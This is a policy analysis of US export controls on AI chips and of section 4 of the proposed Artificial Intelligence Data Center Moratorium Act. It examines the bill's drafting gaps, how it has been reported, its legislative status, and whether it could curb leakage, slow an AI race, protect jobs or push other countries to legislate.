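# Making AI chip exports conditional on the buyer country's AI safety, labour and environmental laws

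## Chips, export licences and conditions: the background

A conditional export policy allows goods to be exported to a country only if a stated condition is met. The United States already has several such policies for advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run systems such as chatbots. Most of the conditions concern who buys the chips and what the buyer does with them. A newer idea would allow exports only to countries whose laws make AI safe, protect workers and limit environmental harm. The most detailed draft of that idea is in the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in March 2026.

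### What the chips do, and why it takes so many

A large AI model is a long list of numbers. To produce an answer, a computer repeatedly multiplies those numbers by the numbers that represent the user's question and adds up the results. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip, usually a descendant of the graphics processors in gaming computers, does many thousands at once. Training uses the same arithmetic on a far larger scale. The computer runs the model on a huge amount of text, measures the error, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats the process.

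The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would need about 320 years to reach the threshold, and a thousand would need about four months. Actual training would take longer, because chips never run at their full rated speed the whole time. According to Ansari, the computing power used for frontier training runs doubles roughly every six months.

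Answering a question with a finished model takes far less computation than training the model, but millions of people may be using it at once, and the operator needs the chips for as long as the service lasts. A country that loses its supply of new chips can still run models on the ones it has, but it can't keep up with countries that still get new ones.

People in the field call this calculating capacity "compute", and Ansari lists reasons they favour it as a target for regulation. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Compute can be measured by counting operations. A government can also withhold a chip, which has to travel from a factory to a customer, but it cannot withhold an algorithm that somebody has already published.

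### Why one government can withhold them

Very few firms can do any given step in making an advanced AI chip. Nvidia, the leading designer, is a Californian company with no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes its chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. It also depends on Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron for other equipment, and American toolmakers supply much of the rest.

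The US government controls this supply chain partly through law and partly through diplomacy. It has direct authority over American chip designers and toolmakers, but the Dutch and Japanese governments make their own decisions about the machines their firms export. If they stopped cooperating, a rival chip industry could get equipment more easily. Ansari argues that the period in which such concentration makes hardware controls practical is already getting shorter. This matters for any policy meant to press foreign legislatures, because they are slow to act.

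### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls chip exports under the Export Administration Regulations. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a Malaysian-owned data-centre company wants to buy 1,000 H100s.

The exporter first looks for the product on the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has a classification number and gives the reasons for control. As the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* explains, a product that falls under the regulations but appears nowhere on the list goes into a catch-all category that takes in most consumer goods, and these mostly ship without a licence. AI chips have their own entry, 3A090, and a chip's speed decides whether it belongs there. The measure is total processing performance,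 or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform at its theoretical best. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers going in. Nvidia's 990 trillion already counts each step twice, so for the H100 MacTOPS is about 495, and

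TPP = 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the main part of the entry, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. Multiplying by bit length means designers gain nothing by switching to shorter numbers. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest figure counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security disregards the faster rates that manufacturers often advertise for data full of zeros that the chip can skip.

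If the limit applied only to speed, a seller could avoid it by dividing the same silicon into several small chips, each under the limit. The entry therefore also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they have at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimetre. A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets that threshold if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less.

The exporter then checks the destination by matching the reasons for control against a chart of countries, or against the country groups named in the entry, to find out whether the sale needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for that transaction. Before November 2026, the licence requirement for AI chips covered roughly 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A rule issued that month added five more, including Malaysia, so our Malaysian buyer's supplier has to apply for a licence.

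The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles applications under a separate review policy, which can be a presumption of approval, a presumption of refusal, or case-by-case review. The choice makes a large difference in practice because few companies apply when refusal is presumed. When BIS moved some sales to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

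An exporter does not need to apply for a licence if the sale meets the terms of a licence exception. But a sale that passes every other check may still need a licence because of who the customer is or what the customer plans to do. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and people, and exports to them usually need a licence even if the goods are not on the control list.

After export, an American-made item stays under the regulations however many times it changes hands, as the Bureau of Industry and Security warns foreign buyers. If the Malaysian company sells its chips to a firm in Vietnam, that is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If it passes them to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer. CustomsMobile's *Transfer (in-country)*, a copy of the regulation, defines an in-country transfer as "a change in end use or end user", so a company can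 also make one by using its chips for a different purpose, without moving them.

TSMC fabricates the H100 in Taiwan, so the chips in the example could go to Malaysia without passing through the United States. They would still fall under US regulations because of the foreign direct product rule. This rule covers foreign-made goods that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Separate rules cover foreign products that contain more than a set percentage of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule kept the chip version of the foreign direct product rule applicable to every destination.

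Not every sale needs a licence, since a chip can be covered by the regulations and still ship freely to, say, Japan. But the exporting government already claims authority over such sales. If it wanted to add a condition for every recipient country, it would mainly have to decide whether to put that condition in the licence requirement, the review policy or the terms of an exception.

### What a condition can attach to

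BIS can assess whether the buying company is trustworthy by asking who owns it, how it guards its buildings and how it screens its own customers. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to the United Arab Emirates but makes an exception for deals involving only certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The same rule requires a licence, anywhere in the world, when the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Renting chips over a network in this way is known as remote access. By the formula above, 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.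 The Malaysian company, with 1,000 chips and no other sites, could rent roughly three-quarters of them to Chinese firms before this control applied.

Some export conditions are promises by the recipient government, perhaps to watch for smuggling or to hold data centres to a security standard, made in return for access to chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tended towards this approach. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes it as giving access to companies and destinations willing to accept certain safety and security measures. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, so it provides no evidence on whether governments would have kept such promises.

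**The recipient country's own statutes.** This condition depends on what Malaysian law requires of AI developers, employers and data centres. The buyer's own conduct doesn't affect whether it passes this test, so even a scrupulous buyer gets nothing if its country lacks the required statutes, and only a parliament can change that. This is the bluntest of the conditions and the only one aimed directly at changing a country's law. The Moratorium Act's condition is of this type, and from here on "conditional export policy" means a rule about the recipient country's statutes.

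A small precedent dates from September 2024, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put new controls on certain semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing items and, in the same rule, created a licence exception for countries that had "implemented equivalent technical controls" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C70*, names Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United Kingdom as eligible. American export law therefore already makes some licensing requirements depend on the buyer country's own rules. Nobody has tried this with labour law or water use, and the 2024 case was easier because the rules in question were export controls on the same items, which officials can compare entry by entry, and BIS had discussed them at length with partner governments beforehand.

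### When officials check, and what they hold out

Exporters must meet some conditions before they ship the chips. Under the January 2026 rule for China, which covers Nvidia's H200 and similar or slower chips, an independent American laboratory must first test samples from each shipment. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has sold to customers for use in the United States. BIS has the most leverage at this stage because the buyer receives no chips until the exporter has met the terms.

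Other conditions continue to apply after delivery. Under the November 2026 control on data centres, chips already installed abroad can need a fresh authorisation if the operator starts using them to serve the restricted companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The control still applies at that point because a change of use counts as a transfer.

A condition about statutes fits neither arrangement neatly. Officials can read a foreign law before they approve a shipment, but they can't tell whether anyone enforces it until some years later. Suppose Malaysia passes the required law, receives its chips and then repeals the law. Under the definitions above, the repeal wouldn't require a new licence, because no chip has moved and no company has changed how it uses one. Unless the drafters add a trigger for this case, the repeal would affect only the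 next order.

A condition can also work as a threat or an offer. The November 2026 rule contains a threat. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or additions to the Entity List. The 2024 exception offers easier access to countries with equivalent controls.

Whether the condition is an offer or a threat depends on the access a country already has. Malaysian buyers now need a licence, so waiving that requirement once Malaysia passed certain laws would be an offer. Japanese buyers generally don't need one, so applying the same test to Japan would threaten its existing access. Most countries are in Japan's position, because the licence requirement for AI chips covers fewer than 50. Washington would have to take away their access before it could make them an offer. The AI Diffusion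 Rule would have done roughly that, with a worldwide licensing system and easier terms for some. BIS dropped the rule amid protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster.

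## What the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would require

The Moratorium Act would take away existing access to AI chips by statute. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, sponsors the Senate version, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, sponsors the House version. Most of the bill concerns the United States, where it would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and data centres. The export ban comes at the end, in section 4 of the official text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The section has fewer than 250 words, and its effect would depend heavily on what it leaves out.

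### What section 4 covers

Section 4 applies to "computing infrastructure hardware", which the bill defines as semiconductors, integrated circuits (chips) and anything containing an integrated circuit, such as computers, network equipment and storage systems. The definition has no speed threshold, so it covers a cheap voltage regulator as well as an H100.

Other chip proposals in the same Congress are narrower. A Senate amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2025) would have made it US policy to deny export licences for the most powerful AI chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more, the same threshold as in BIS's main entry for AI chips. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* would require a licence to send certain integrated circuits to "countries of concern". Both would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's chip rules, while Section 4 only borrows definitions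 from it. The two proposals would therefore fit into an existing system of licences and penalties.

The bill borrows its definitions of export, re-export and in-country transfer, the acts that the Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit. A foreign company could keep using the hardware it already has, because ordinary use is none of these, but it could not sell a server to a neighbour for large-scale AI work. It probably couldn't switch its own server from web hosting to AI training either, because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. Section 4 has no clause on remote access, so the company could rent chips in an American data centre.

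The clause covers hardware only if it is for use in an "artificial intelligence data center" or otherwise for training or deploying AI models "at scale". It therefore would not stop most American electronics exports, such as a laptop for a student. Read literally, the ban would cover a door-badge reader for an AI data centre.

Section 4 defines neither phrase. Section 3 defines an AI data centre, but only for the domestic moratorium, because the definition begins "In this section". Under that definition, connected sites under common control count as an AI data centre if their operator uses them to develop or run AI models at scale. They also count if they have a power capacity above 20 megawatts and are equipped either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or to cool components with liquid. The second test doesn't mention AI, so a liquid-cooled supercomputer above 20 megawatts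 that only forecasts the weather would qualify.

If Commerce officials applied this definition to section 4, a foreign weather service with such a machine could not buy new storage drives for it unless its country passed the test. If they didn't, they would have to write their own. A court might well use the section 3 definition because it is the only one in the bill, but an exporter could argue that Congress expressly limited it to that section.

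The bill never sets a number for "at scale". A phone maker that puts a small model on 50 million handsets is arguably deploying AI at scale, though the drafters probably didn't have phones in mind.

### The laws a country would need

The ban applies to any country that does not "have in effect" statutes or regulations comparable to the laws described in section 3(b)(1), and to any person in such a country. Because regulations count, a ministry in some countries could meet part of the test without a vote in parliament. A law that has passed but not yet taken effect would not count. Section 3(b)(1) joins its requirements with "and", which suggests that a country needs to meet all of them. The requirements fall into three groups, or limbs.

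Under the safety requirement, the federal government must review and approve AI products before their release. Officials would have to check that each product works, is safe to use and poses no threat to working families' health and welfare, to people's privacy and civil rights, or to humanity's future. The requirement has no exemption for small or low-risk products, so as written it covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model.

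The worker provision requires that the economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers, not only the wealthy owners of large technology companies. It lists two means, without ruling out others: policies to prevent AI from displacing people from their jobs, and measures to share the companies' wealth with the people of the United States. It contains nothing specific on wages, working hours or unions.

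Those appear in the data-centre limb, which applies to AI data centres that companies build or upgrade after the American moratorium ends. The laws must ensure that

- the data centre does not raise consumers' utility or electricity bills;
- it does not worsen the threat of climate change or harm the environment;
- the communities it would affect have the power to approve or reject it;
- it receives no government subsidy for construction, upgrading or operation;
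- it creates union jobs with strong labour standards, including prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labour agreements, which are contracts with unions that set the terms of work for a whole construction project.

A country with strong labour law could still fail to qualify for chip exports because it has no rule about union jobs at data centres. It would not have to stop building data centres, because section 4 refers only to the laws described in section 3(b)(1), not to the moratorium. It also would not have to copy the quarterly public reports on each data centre's water, energy, emissions, noise and wages that section 3(c) would require from the US Secretary of Energy.

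Section 3 is written for American law, and some of its phrases make little sense as tests of foreign laws. A German law that shared AI wealth with Germans would presumably be comparable to one that shared it with "the people of the United States", but nothing in the text confirms this. The data-centre requirement starts to apply when the American moratorium ends, and it isn't clear what date a foreign parliament should put in its own law. Officials would have to settle such points by interpreting the word "comparable".

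### What would happen on the day of enactment

The Secretary would have to prohibit these exports from the date of enactment. The American laws against which foreign laws are to be compared would not exist by then, since their absence is the reason for the moratorium. The better reading is that officials would use the description of those laws in section 3(b)(1), because section 4 refers to the laws "described" there and the description would exist from the first day. One could also argue that no comparison is possible until Congress passes the laws.

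On that reading, the United States would not meet the standard it sets for buyer countries. American buyers could still buy chips, because section 4 restricts only exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, but the moratorium would stop them from putting the chips into new or upgraded AI data centres. Nvidia's remaining market for large-scale AI use would be foreign countries that already had comparable laws, and existing American sites to the extent that replacing old chips doesn't count as "upgrading". The bill doesn't define that word either.

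The standard could also change once Congress passed detailed laws, because the Secretary might then measure other countries against those details. A country that had met the loose description could fail without having changed its own laws.

Section 4 does not set out how the Secretary would reach a decision. It has no deadline, no application process for foreign governments, no published list of countries that pass, no appeal and no schedule for reviewing a country again. Exporters would have no licence to apply for, and the Secretary would have no power to waive the ban for an ally, a hospital or a military need. The section makes no allowance for goods already in transit and sets no penalties of its own. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and inspect sites, but only for the moratorium and the data-centre reports, not for exports.

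The Commerce Department could fill some of these gaps with regulations under the 2018 statute. It probably could not create licences or waivers that way, because under the bill the Secretary "shall prohibit" the exports, and a licence would allow what Congress had told him to forbid. The same words put the duty on the Secretary and not directly on companies, so an exporter that shipped a server after enactment but before Commerce had issued any order could plausibly argue that it had broken no rule.

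Section 4, which contains the export ban, also has no clause for ending it, although the bill's title refers only to a moratorium. The moratorium in section 3 would end when Congress passed the required laws and included a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium under this subsection". American companies could then go back to building data centres, but the export ban would continue for every country without comparable laws until Congress repealed or amended it. This makes sense for a rule meant to influence foreign laws, since a foreign government would have less reason to legislate if the ban ended once Congress passed its own laws.

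### A server bound for Germany

Suppose a German-owned cloud company in Frankfurt orders a server with eight H100s. Nvidia designed the chips in California, TSMC made them in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese manufacturer assembled the server and will ship it straight to Frankfurt. Today the buyer generally needs no licence, unless it plans to rent out a very large amount of compute to Chinese firms.

Under section 4, the server is covered hardware because it contains integrated circuits, and the shipment from Taiwan to Germany is a re-export. The bill has no clause on foreign-made goods, but it takes its definition of re-export from the statute behind the current rules. Those rules already apply to these chips through the foreign direct product rule, so Commerce could easily treat the shipment as covered.

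If the Frankfurt site draws 30 megawatts and cools its processors with liquid, it is an AI data centre under the section 3 definition, whatever its customers do there. A 5-megawatt, air-cooled site would count only if its operator developed or ran AI models at scale. A cloud company may not know in advance whether it will do so, because its customers decide what to run. BIS's existing end-use controls commonly depend on what the exporter knows. Section 4 has no such standard, so it is unclear how far the manufacturer would have to investigate.

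The Secretary would have to decide whether the law in force in Germany is comparable to the three requirements. European Union regulations apply directly there, so the EU's AI Act would presumably count along with German statutes. If Germany did not generally require government approval before an AI product goes on sale, the Secretary might reject German law for that reason or might accept different safeguards. The manufacturer has no procedure for getting that decision before it ships.

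If the answer is no, the sale cannot go ahead. The company could try to have the server delivered to a site it owns in a country that passes, but section 4 also bans exports to "any person in" a failing country, and the company is in Germany. A subsidiary in the other country might be able to place the order, because the ban depends on where the buyer is, not who owns it. By contrast, BIS's data-centre rule of November 2026 depends on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent.

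If the server had reached Frankfurt before enactment, the company could keep it and run AI on it. The ban would cover selling it to another German data centre to run AI, because that would be an in-country transfer. These rules would not change when Congress ended the domestic moratorium.

### How the sponsors and the press have described the ban

*Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, describes a ban on a narrower range of hardware than the bill does. It says the United States would stop exporting "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware" to places without suitable laws, but the words "US-origin" and "advanced" do not appear in section 4. The summary also omits the two end uses, which are the main limit in section 4. It applies the ban to any "country or entity" without the necessary laws, which does not work for companies because they do not have laws. The bill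 instead applies the test to the country the person is in.

Official descriptions of the test differ. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, March 2026) describes it as covering safety, workers and the environment, in line with the bill. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, June 2026) describes the ban as covering countries that lack "equivalent safety and environmental laws". That wording omits workers, and "equivalent" sounds stricter than the bill's "comparable". If the bill became law, a court might use such statements to interpret an unclear phrase, but it could not use them to add a limit that Congress had left out.

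Some press coverage repeats this confusion. NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* lists the protections that Congress would have to pass, then reports that the ban on exporting AI chips would last "until said protections are put in place". A reader would take this to mean that exports resume once the American laws pass, but that condition applies to the moratorium, not to the export ban in section 4. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* attributes two sentences from the sponsors' summary to the "legislative text". IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026) correctly reports that the export restriction applies to countries that lack comparable safeguards.

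The House bill does not clear up any of these points, because its sections 3 and 4 have the same wording as the Senate bill's, according to a copy of the U.S. Congress text dated 4 June that Ocasio-Cortez's office published. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also marks the two bills as the same.

### Where the bills stand

The Senate bill, S. 4214, dates from 25 March 2026. Sanders was its only sponsor, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed no cosponsors at the start of June. The Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Export controls usually go to the Banking Committee, which received the AI OVERWATCH Act, so section 4 did not go to the senators who know that field best.

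Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 9442 on 24 June with nine cosponsors. The U.S. Congress record shows that the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and to the Committee on Foreign Affairs, which handles export controls. LegiScan listed 14 cosponsors, all Democrats, at the end of August. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile commentary from early November, put the number at 20.

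Neither bill had left committee by the end of August, according to LegiScan. As of early August, PolicySoup's tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), listed no hearings, committee meetings or amendments for the Senate bill.

The election of 3 November changed the prospects for data-centre legislation. Democrats won both houses and will hold 56 Senate seats, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Two days after the vote, Heffernan reports, Sanders posted a call for a "National data center moratorium now". But ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, President Trump could veto a bill, and some Democrats oppose a moratorium.

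Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Republican, has also called for a moratorium. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reproduces a list he posted on 11 November of things Senate Republicans should do before losing their majority. One item reads, in full, "MORATORIUM on data centers". VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* reposts a Washington Examiner report in which his spokesperson said the moratorium would last until Congress guarantees that rates will not rise. Neither statement mentions exports, foreign laws or chips. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) describes his concerns as mainly electricity costs and accountability, neither of which requires conditions on other countries' laws. His call for a moratorium is therefore not evidence of Republican support for section 4.

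Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Reuters expects Democrats to introduce a range of bills on AI and data centres next year (*US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*, carried by The Standard). Most of the bills they have promoted since the election are narrower, such as a ban on data centres on public land.

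Sanders has put much of his recent effort into a different bill. In September he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which would pause advanced AI development and prohibit systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It will also lapse in January. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, includes export controls among the policies the United States should use to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, but does not tie them to other countries' labour or environmental laws. In a speech in early December, reported in Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, Sanders looked forward to a law that "pauses advanced AI and bans superintelligence". If he reintroduces the Moratorium Act in January,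 he could correct section 4, keep it as it is or drop it.

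## Deciding what the condition is meant to achieve

The bill does not state the purpose of section 4, and anyone who wants to correct the section needs to know what it is for. The bill's findings quote many executives and scientists on the dangers of AI but never mention exports. Withholding chips from countries without certain laws could serve at least four purposes. It could stop data centres from moving abroad when the United States restricts them, slow an international race, press other countries to legislate, or keep American companies from supplying harmful uses, whether or not that prevents those uses.

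Each purpose requires a different rule. Suppose the United States blocks chip exports to a country, which then buys the same amount of compute from a Chinese supplier. The ban has failed if it was meant to slow the AI race, but it has worked if the aim was to keep American companies from taking part in that country's AI. Or suppose a country passes every law on the list, gets its chips and builds data centres as fast as it can. The condition has then achieved its purpose if that was to improve the country's laws, but not if it was to reduce the number of data centres.

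### Stopping data centres from moving abroad

If the United States stops building data centres, companies will build some of them elsewhere. TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026) predicts that investment would go to allies such as Canada and Australia, and compares this to the movement of factories offshore in the 1990s. The usual name for this is leakage:

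leakage rate = foreign capacity added because of the restriction ÷ domestic capacity forgone

net worldwide cut = domestic capacity forgone × (1 − leakage rate)

Suppose a moratorium halts American data centres that would have drawn 10 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, and developers build 6 GW abroad instead. The leakage rate is 60%, and the world has 4 GW less data-centre capacity than it would have had. These figures and the ones that follow are invented to show the arithmetic.

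Now suppose an export ban blocks 5 of the 6 GW because the host countries fail the test. Only 1 GW gets built abroad, so leakage falls to 10% and the net cut rises to 9 GW. If other suppliers then provide chips for 3 of the 5 blocked GW, which is called backfill, leakage rises to 40%.

The ban would also block projects unrelated to the moratorium. Suppose the countries that fail the condition were going to build another 5 GW for their own customers, and 3 GW of that still gets built through backfill. The other 2 GW is never built, which offsets some of the relocation.

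| Case | Foreign capacity added | Leakage rate | Net worldwide cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium alone | 6 GW | 60% | 4 GW |
| Export ban, no backfill | 1 GW | 10% | 9 GW |
| Export ban with backfill | 4 GW | 40% | 6 GW |
| Same, counting projects planned anyway | 2 GW | 20% | 8 GW |

The bottom row looks like an improvement only to someone who wants fewer data centres everywhere. For a drafter worried about relocation, the problem is that the condition has cancelled data centres that German or Japanese companies were going to build for customers in their own countries. A narrower rule could restrict only purchases above what a country was already on course to buy.

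Gigawatts also measure the strain on power grids better than they measure AI development. If the replacement chips do less work per watt, 3 GW of them would use as much electricity as 3 GW of Nvidia's chips but provide less computing power for AI.

A more basic problem with Section 4 as a remedy for leakage is that a country could meet its test without limiting construction. If Canada passed the required laws, developers could move all 6 GW there and import the chips legally while American sites stayed closed. To stop relocation, the condition would have to require a limit on new capacity similar to the American one. Congress could also reduce leakage by forbidding less at home. The GRID Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed in February 2026 according to Newsweek, would make data centres bring their own power source so that other customers don't pay for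 it. That would make building in the United States more expensive but wouldn't stop it.

### Slowing an international race

The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, one of the bill's sponsors, announced that the bill "will stop a global race" to be first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build an AI that destroys the planet, and that it would do so through the export ban.

A simple game helps to test this. The United States and China each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell of the table, the first number is the result's value to the United States and the second is its value to China, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

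| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 when both could have had 3 by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the name to American AI companies, each of which would lose too much by slowing down alone.

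The bill's findings suggest a different game. The text published by U.S. Congress cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had also paused. It also cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither man would slow down even then, because racing while everyone else slows has the highest payoff. If they meant what they said, they value slowing together at 4 and racing alone at only 3.

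With those payoffs, the obstacle is trust. Let p be the probability that the other side slows. On average, slowing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better when p is above one half. If slowing alone would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, p has to be above seven eighths. A government in that position would want inspectors before it agreed to slow.

The bill does nothing to raise p. Its moratorium would start at once, whatever other countries did, and no clause requires the president to negotiate. TBPN Digest similarly criticises the bill for citing leaders whose support depends on other countries while leaving out the diplomacy. Hassabis and Amodei also lead companies rather than governments, and Amodei has since been clearer about how far he would go. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We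 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), though he still wants to slow it.

An export ban could work without trust if it penalised racing heavily enough. If China loses k points in the earlier table whenever it races, slowing becomes its better choice once k is greater than 1, whatever the United States does. But this works only if China loses the chips when it races and gets them when it slows.

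Under Section 4, a country with the required laws on product review, workers and data centres would get the chips however fast it developed AI. The required review covers products before release, so a company could keep training more powerful models for its own use. A country that did slow down would still lose access to the chips if it had no rule about union jobs at data centres.

It is also unclear how much China would mind. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200, but Beijing has avoided the chip to develop its own industry. It also describes Chinese firms renting better American chips in South-East Asian data centres, so at least some of them want the hardware. Section 4 could cut off new chips to those data centres if their host countries failed the test, which might slow Chinese developers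 whatever their government chose.

Most of the countries that section 4 would cut off aren't in the race. mtslive's *America First* describes China as the only country besides the United States with a serious AI sector. So the sponsors could credibly claim that the ban would slow some developers, but not that it would stop a global race.

People also disagree about the payoffs. Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", which would make racing alone by far the best result. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes this zero-sum view as common among American policymakers and think tanks, who expect the first country to reach human-level AI to use it for strategic gain. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly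 better model leads to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. If he is right, winning is worth less than the racers think, and the game is closer to the one Hassabis and Amodei described.

### Whether one country can protect jobs alone

The race to eliminate jobs needs separate treatment, because no government is trying to win it. The fear is that foreign companies will cut costs by automating, forcing American companies to do the same or lose customers.

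How well a domestic limit on automation protects jobs depends on whether the work can be done from abroad. The bill's findings cite reported plans by Jeff Bezos to replace at least 600,000 Amazon warehouse workers with robots. Congress could restrict or tax that without help from other countries, because the warehouses have to be near Amazon's customers. Insurance claims, however, can be processed abroad. Suppose an American firm pays people $10 a claim to process them, and a foreign rival using AI charges $2. A law against automating the American firm's jobs would protect them only until its clients switched to the rival. To prevent that, Congress would also have to restrict or tax the imported service.

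A chip ban is an indirect way to do this. It might raise the rival's price from $2 to $3, which wouldn't save anyone's job. The rival may already have enough chips to run its model, and section 4 would let it rent more in an American data centre. The worker limb makes more sense if the rival's government responds with its own law against displacement, because then both firms face the same restriction. This is the best labour argument for the condition, but it works only if the governments of America's main competitors change their laws.

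A country acting alone can protect incomes more easily than jobs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed training grants, tax incentives for employers who keep their staff, and wage insurance, which pays workers part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support, perhaps funded by taxes on the companies concerned or on capital gains. A country can do all of this alone if it can collect the taxes. But Amodei thinks employment crises can spread across borders, so he wants governments to coordinate their support policies.

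Ocasio-Cortez blamed AI for more than 54,000 American layoffs in 2025, according to IBTimes UK. That is a small number in a workforce of over 160 million, though it may grow. The figure also doesn't separate people whose own employer automated their work from people whose employer lost business to an automated rival abroad. Only the second group could benefit from a rule about foreign countries.

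### Pressing other countries to legislate

If the aim is to change foreign laws, foreign governments must be able to satisfy the rule, because a country that expects to fail whatever it does has no reason to try. The rule needs a standard clear enough for a parliament to enact, a deadline for the official decision, and access to chips for countries that meet the standard. Section 4 has none of this procedure and gives no credit for passing only some of the laws. A rule designed to get laws passed might give partial access for partial compliance.

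Amodei proposes a version of the same bargain in his June essay. He wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Countries less naturally aligned with the founders could join once they were "prepared to meet the coalition's standards". Members would coordinate rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and would have to reject AI-powered repression. They would also cooperate on employment, but he doesn't propose union jobs or community vetoes as conditions of entry.

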